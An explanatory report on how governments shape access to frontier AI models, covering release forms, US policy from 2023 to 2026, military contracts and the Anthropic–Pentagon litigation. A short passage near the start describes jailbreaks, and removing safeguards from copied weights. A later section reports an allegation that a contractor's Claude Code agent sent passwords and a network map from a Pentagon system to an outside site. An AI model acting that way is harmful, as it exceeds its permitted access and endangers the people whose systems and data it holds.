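# Government Involvement in AI and Access to Frontier Systems

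## What is a frontier AI system, and how can a government affect who uses it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It loses that status once better models overtake it. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini, all from American developers. Chinese companies are some months behind.

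Governments want frontier models for their own armed forces and agencies. They also worry that other people could use the models to cause harm, above all by breaking into computer networks or developing biological and chemical weapons. By 2026, several governments were buying frontier models and testing them before release, and the United States had begun to influence which customers could use them.

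### Models, weights and safeguards

A model learns from examples. During training, software adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's many small processing units to improve its answers. The numbers that record these strengths are called weights. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. But the finished weights are just computer files, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement.

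Most people use AI through an AI system, which combines a model with other software, and never handle the model's weights directly. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to a model such as GPT-5.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with prohibited tasks. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, while filters and monitoring run alongside the model on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can try to undo the refusal training.

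A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, often by wording a request cleverly. A universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited tasks, is much more alarming than a narrow one, which works on only a few. Safeguards improved during 2025 but remained unreliable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

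### The forms access can take

A new model's first users are the company's own staff. Some of them can change its weights or switch off its safeguards, and many use it in their daily work. Bengio and colleagues list this internal use among the main gaps in public knowledge. The company can end an employee's access at any time, and a government may be able to make it do so. The American export directive of June 2026, for example, extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

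Outside testers come next. They may work for a government, an independent evaluation group or a security firm, and they try to find out what the model can do and how it fails. Testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses every question about hacking, so developers often give government evaluators a version with reduced or removed safeguards, as ExecutiveGov reported. There is no agreement on how much access testers need. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, which the British defence institute RUSI criticised in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can end a test by closing the tester's account.

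Developers can give selected users a version with fewer safeguards for real work. Companies and officials often use the term "trusted partners" for organisations chosen to use a model before the public or with fewer restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through its Project Glasswing, alongside a public model, Claude Fable 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, so defenders can use it on security problems that the public version will not handle. The developer still runs the model and can withdraw it.

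Any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the public version, a stage known as general availability. People use it in a chat window or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Developers can still deliberately limit what the public version does. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them.

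Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten a filter, block one customer or switch the model off for everyone. Even after a model is switched off, customers keep the answers they already have, and a competitor can train another model on those answers, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation can spread advanced abilities even from models whose weights never leave the company.

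Users have the most freedom with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models open source, but most developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, keep sensitive data to themselves and adapt the model to a neglected language. They can also remove its safeguards and share the altered copy.

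Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, also notes that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

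A company can take a model through several of these forms in turn. In a staged release, it gives the model to successively larger groups instead of to everyone at once, as OpenAI tried as early as 2019 with GPT-2. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, a government can end access within hours by instructing that one company, but it can't do this after the weights are public.

### Five roles for a government

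A government can affect access as a customer, tester, gatekeeper, regulator or controller of exports. These roles have different legal bases, and a company has more freedom to refuse the government in some than in others.

As a customer, a government buys models for its own staff and negotiates the terms of use. For example, in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 of 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security professionals (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

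As a tester, a government examines a model and tells the developer, and perhaps other officials, what it found. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI that autumn) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing does not itself block anything, but it gives officials knowledge they may act on in another role.

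A gatekeeper decides, formally or through pressure, who gets a model and when. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it agreed that the government would approve customers one by one during a preview period, the American news outlet SAN (2026) reported, citing The Guardian.

A regulator applies rules that a legislature has passed and every company in scope must follow. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

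Export controls restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including those living inside the country. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by suspending access for every customer.

A single department can hold several of these powers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Lutnick, who heads the department, sent the export directive and also pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' consent before even a limited release of GPT-5.6. A developer that agrees to a voluntary test is therefore dealing with a department that also has compulsory powers.

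### How American policy changed course

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It was the first broad American attempt to keep track of frontier models. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies; it needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly trained model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition covered such models even if their developers had added safeguards against these uses.

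The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The government would have learned of powerful models early, but these reporting rules did not require companies to get its approval before releasing them.

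Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions he cancelled in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed another order telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Some earlier arrangements survived, including the August 2024 agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to let the government test their models. CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

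Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, 2025, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*). He was chiefly criticizing Europe, where the AI Act had taken effect the previous August. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI. The United States and Britain declined (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*).

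The administration kept this position through 2025, and in December Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Despite its aversion to rules, the administration did set some for government purchases. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, as the law firm McDermott recounts in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

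In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, and withheld it from the public. Officials faced the prospect that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less cautious, as Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) noted. By early May the White House was discussing government review of new models before release. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* named Mythos as the trigger but also cited growing public concern in both parties and the departure of David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett went furthest in public, speaking on 6 May of releasing models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. The Food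 and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it.

The order Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much milder. It invites developers to show the government their most cyber-capable models early, and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. The administration's formal policy had thus moved from leaving developers alone to asking for their cooperation. Its conduct that summer went further. The export directive to Anthropic came ten days after the order, and the customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, both before the 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary scheme.

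### Timeline, 2025 and 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI leadership. |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks against heavy regulation in Paris; the United States and Britain decline to sign the summit declaration. |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan; Executive Order 14319 sets neutrality standards for language models that agencies buy. |
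| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws. |
| March 2026 | Anthropic sues the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public. |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary early access for the government. |
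| 5 June 2026 | Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on the use of frontier models by national security staff. |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users. |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models; Anthropic suspends access for all customers. |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6, with government approval of each customer. |
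| 1 August 2026 | Deadline for agencies to set up the classified test and the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. |
| Autumn 2026 | The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, becomes CAISSI. |

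## How do armed forces obtain and use frontier AI?

Armed forces generally buy the same commercial models that businesses use and run them on more secure computers. In the United States, a company needs a contract and a security approval before military staff can use its model. The contract also determines what the military may do with the model and whether the developer can later change or withdraw it.

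### Contracts and security approval

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amount. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows for combat, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps.

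Several headquarters were already using an Army service that offered a choice of language models, and the Pentagon had built models into its data platforms. One of these platforms, Maven Smart System, grew out of a project to analyse drone footage.

Before staff can give a model sensitive data, the Pentagon must approve the computing environment it runs in. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest approval for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon's network for unclassified work, NIPRNet, connects to the internet. Its networks for classified material (SIPRNet) and top-secret material (JWICS) have no connection to outside networks.

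Approval can take months. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's staff platform, GenAI.mil (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June the company expected to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). Staff got access on 31 August, after what Tucker described as months of security testing (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). They started with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had a newer version, GPT-5.6 Terra, which it promised to add soon.

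Staff and contractors can also bypass the process. In October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a NIPRNet system that several intelligence agencies used. The tool reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

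### The staff platform, GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform for military and civilian staff, in December 2025. At first, the platform offered only Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, both with IL5 approval. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that the Pentagon had also planned to add Claude but dropped the plan after its dispute with Anthropic.

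The Pentagon's AI users grew from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million the following June, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Department of War said that 1.7 million of its more than 3 million personnel had joined the GenAI.mil platform by the end of August. In September, a senior official said more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026).

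The August figure covers everyone who had ever joined, while the September figure covers one week. If both are right, at least 300,000 people joined in the weeks around the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* called the June figure a daily number, while DefenseScoop wrote only that 1.5 million people were using the platform.

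### Classified networks

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work, and Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing contract. The Next Web reported that Google's deal gives the Pentagon API access to Gemini on classified networks.

On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced a wider set of agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because Elon Musk had merged it with xAI, and it now sells Grok to the government as Starshield AI. Some of the others, such as Oracle, mainly supply the computing services that a developer needs to run a model inside a closed network.

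All eight companies agreed to provide their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon wants the models to combine data from many sources, help staff understand a situation and support decisions in operations. It announced agreements to deploy the products, so some may not have been running in May.

Practical obstacles remained, and on 27 October Michael ordered a study of how commercial suppliers get security authorisation, network access and accounts on classified systems. The study will also examine whether a single approval could serve several parts of the department, and whether purchasing rules suit commercial AI. It was due to begin by 26 November and may take a year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

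### What the models do

Most of the uses officials describe publicly are office work. Staff use GenAI.mil to write job descriptions and reports to Congress. The Pentagon expects ChatGPT to help with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and suggests Grok for market research and supply chains.

Some units build their own tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The Army also has a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported these examples from a conference in November 2026.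 Hetrick's figures come from the team that built the tools, and they measure speed, not accuracy.

Combining documents can itself create a security problem. At the same conference, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supplies and deployment plans. If it were asked which units will struggle in the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment more sensitive than any of the documents it used.

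There is much less public evidence about combat. The Pentagon confirmed in 2025 that it had put language models inside Maven. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, it has also confirmed that it wants frontier models on classified networks, which the military uses for work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

Claims about particular operations rest on press reports. The military reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* states that American forces used Anthropic's technology in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account explains what a language model did. Analysts could have used one to summarise intercepted messages or, far more contentiously, to propose targets.

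AI suppliers may not know how armed forces use their models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that Anthropic's chief executive does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, campaigned inside the company against its military deal.

### The terms of use

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to Turner. Under this term, a supplier cannot forbid any lawful military use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted such terms and Anthropic refused.

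OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported clauses from Google's deal. Google confirmed the deal, but Reuters could not verify the reported wording.

| Subject | OpenAI (published extracts) | Google (reported clauses) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | Any lawful government purpose |
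| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | The model "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance |
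| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion, by its own account | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Company's power over use | OpenAI may end the contract if the government breaks its terms, by its own account | Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might loosen the limit by changing that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not weaken it. But the published clause gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous weapons, not for the general reference to "Department policy".

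Another of OpenAI's safeguards is to supply the model only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan agreed that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. But a model on a distant server could still choose targets for a weapon to attack. Preventing that depends on the contract and on OpenAI's filters and staff.

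The February version of OpenAI's contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but it left an important gap because American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published by Transformer, argued that the contract did not secure the limits OpenAI had announced. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

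On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, which expressly covers purchased data. The company also reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. These additions closed much of the gap, but the ban still covers only "intentional" surveillance, so it may allow the military to collect information about Americans while targeting someone else. Outsiders can't check how the rest of the contract affects these promises, a problem The Intercept (2026) raised soon after the deal.

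Google's reported terms are weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance, while Google's did not. He read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. The clause on weapons and surveillance is ambiguous, since "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply to both. If it does, the contract would allow even mass surveillance of Americans with enough human supervision. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had disclosed a smaller share of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

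In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This statement of policy would not give Google a legal remedy if the Pentagon disagreed about what oversight was appropriate.

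### Who controls the model after installation

A developer keeps its usual power to monitor, change or withdraw a model on a military network only if the contract and the way the model is installed allow it.

OpenAI says it runs its own safety software in the military deployment, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests). It can update these, and staff with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI therefore has some way to discover a breach before deciding whether to end the contract. Under Google's reported terms, Google must help weaken its filters if the government asks, and it has no say over individual operations.

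The Pentagon can change suppliers. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, Tom's Hardware reported. With several models on the same network, one company's withdrawal would disrupt military work less, and each company would have less bargaining power over the terms. But replacing a model can be slow. The military was still using Anthropic's models in late April, almost two months after the Pentagon ordered their removal.

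### Objections from Google staff

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage as part of the military's targeting work. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those commitments in February 2025.

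In late February 2026 Turner organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed similar lines, and about 250 colleagues signed. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of bulk data to profile people not already under investigation. The terms would still have allowed military use for missile defence and logistics, and a neutral auditor would have checked compliance.

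Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, on 1 April. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, and Turner says they did not give him an assessment before Google signed. This is Turner's own account, and he left out most private conversations, so it reveals little about management's reasons.

On 27 April, the day Google amended its contract, hundreds of employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter had about 600 signatures when the deal became public and around a thousand by early May.

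Google did not reconsider. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", as Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reported. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis defended military work more generally, saying that the world had become more dangerous, that democracies needed support, and that Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks.

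Google turns down some military projects. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner objects that reviewers need a specific project to judge. When a company sells general access for any lawful purpose on a secret network, its reviewers may never learn of the uses they would have rejected.

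Staff had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where they had once organised. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms.

Some employees, including Turner, left. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Others sought union recognition, and in May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind in Britain backed the bid. They wanted Google to end Israeli and American military use of its AI, restore its old commitments on weapons and surveillance, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

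After talks with Google DeepMind's management failed, two unions applied on 12 November for a formal ballot through the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes. The company replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December staff were preparing to vote on a union that would represent about 1,200 people. Recognition would let the union negotiate for a right to refuse projects, but would not itself cancel any contract.

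### Other armed forces

Many American allies also depend on American suppliers. Israel's military gets cloud computing and AI tools from Google and Amazon through a contract called Project Nimbus. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters. NATO said the system includes language models and that its uses include intelligence, targeting and planning. That September, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI tools for military planning and targeting.

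France has put more weight on national control. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a developer based in Paris, to run Mistral's models on French infrastructure. An American export order or a change in an American company's terms would not directly cut off the ministry's access to those models.

China's military can use open-weight models without any supplier's agreement. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The researchers wrote that it was for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, but their paper is not evidence that military units used it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not recall the weights. Chinese forces have since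 turned to domestic models as well. In 2025 Reuters found procurement notices for military systems built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

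## Can a company refuse military uses and remain a supplier?

Anthropic was the only large AI developer to refuse the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. The lawsuits that followed were over whether the Pentagon could treat the refusal as a threat to national security, and so forbid other companies to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under one law, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under another, and that ruling keeps the exclusion in force.

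### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July Anthropic won its contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and finds no documented concern about supply chain risk in the years before the dispute.

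Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The terms permitted many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used an installed model nor technically block a forbidden use.

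In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for the staff platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued the memo that set the "any lawful use" rule for all AI suppliers.

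An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The dispute worsened when Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a future operation. The record does not establish whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the government does not dispute that he said so.

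Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

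### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it had nothing to do with defence. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had cut off access to Claude or begun to.

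The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, one business day later. On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two separate statutes, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by about 1 September, and to write the prohibition into current and future defence contracts.

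More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

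Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

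### Two statutes, two definitions

Both laws let the Pentagon shut out a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon systems through a globalised technology industry | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
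| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product or its data |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that agencies buy, directly or through contractors |
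| Safeguard against misuse | Consultation with officials and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an agency head may postpone if the need is urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

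Under either law, the official in charge must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law authorises the Pentagon to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them for months. Lin thought that asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

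Evidence in the case undermined the Pentagon's main technical argument. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after installation on Pentagon systems. To change an installed model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version, but Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

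Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He asserted that no less intrusive measures were available, but he discussed none in his determination or his letters to Congress. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

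Lin's order set aside the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised the restriction on contractors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, which she thought the company had barely argued. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

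### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reprinted a Bloomberg Law passage that wrongly credits Henderson with the majority opinion.

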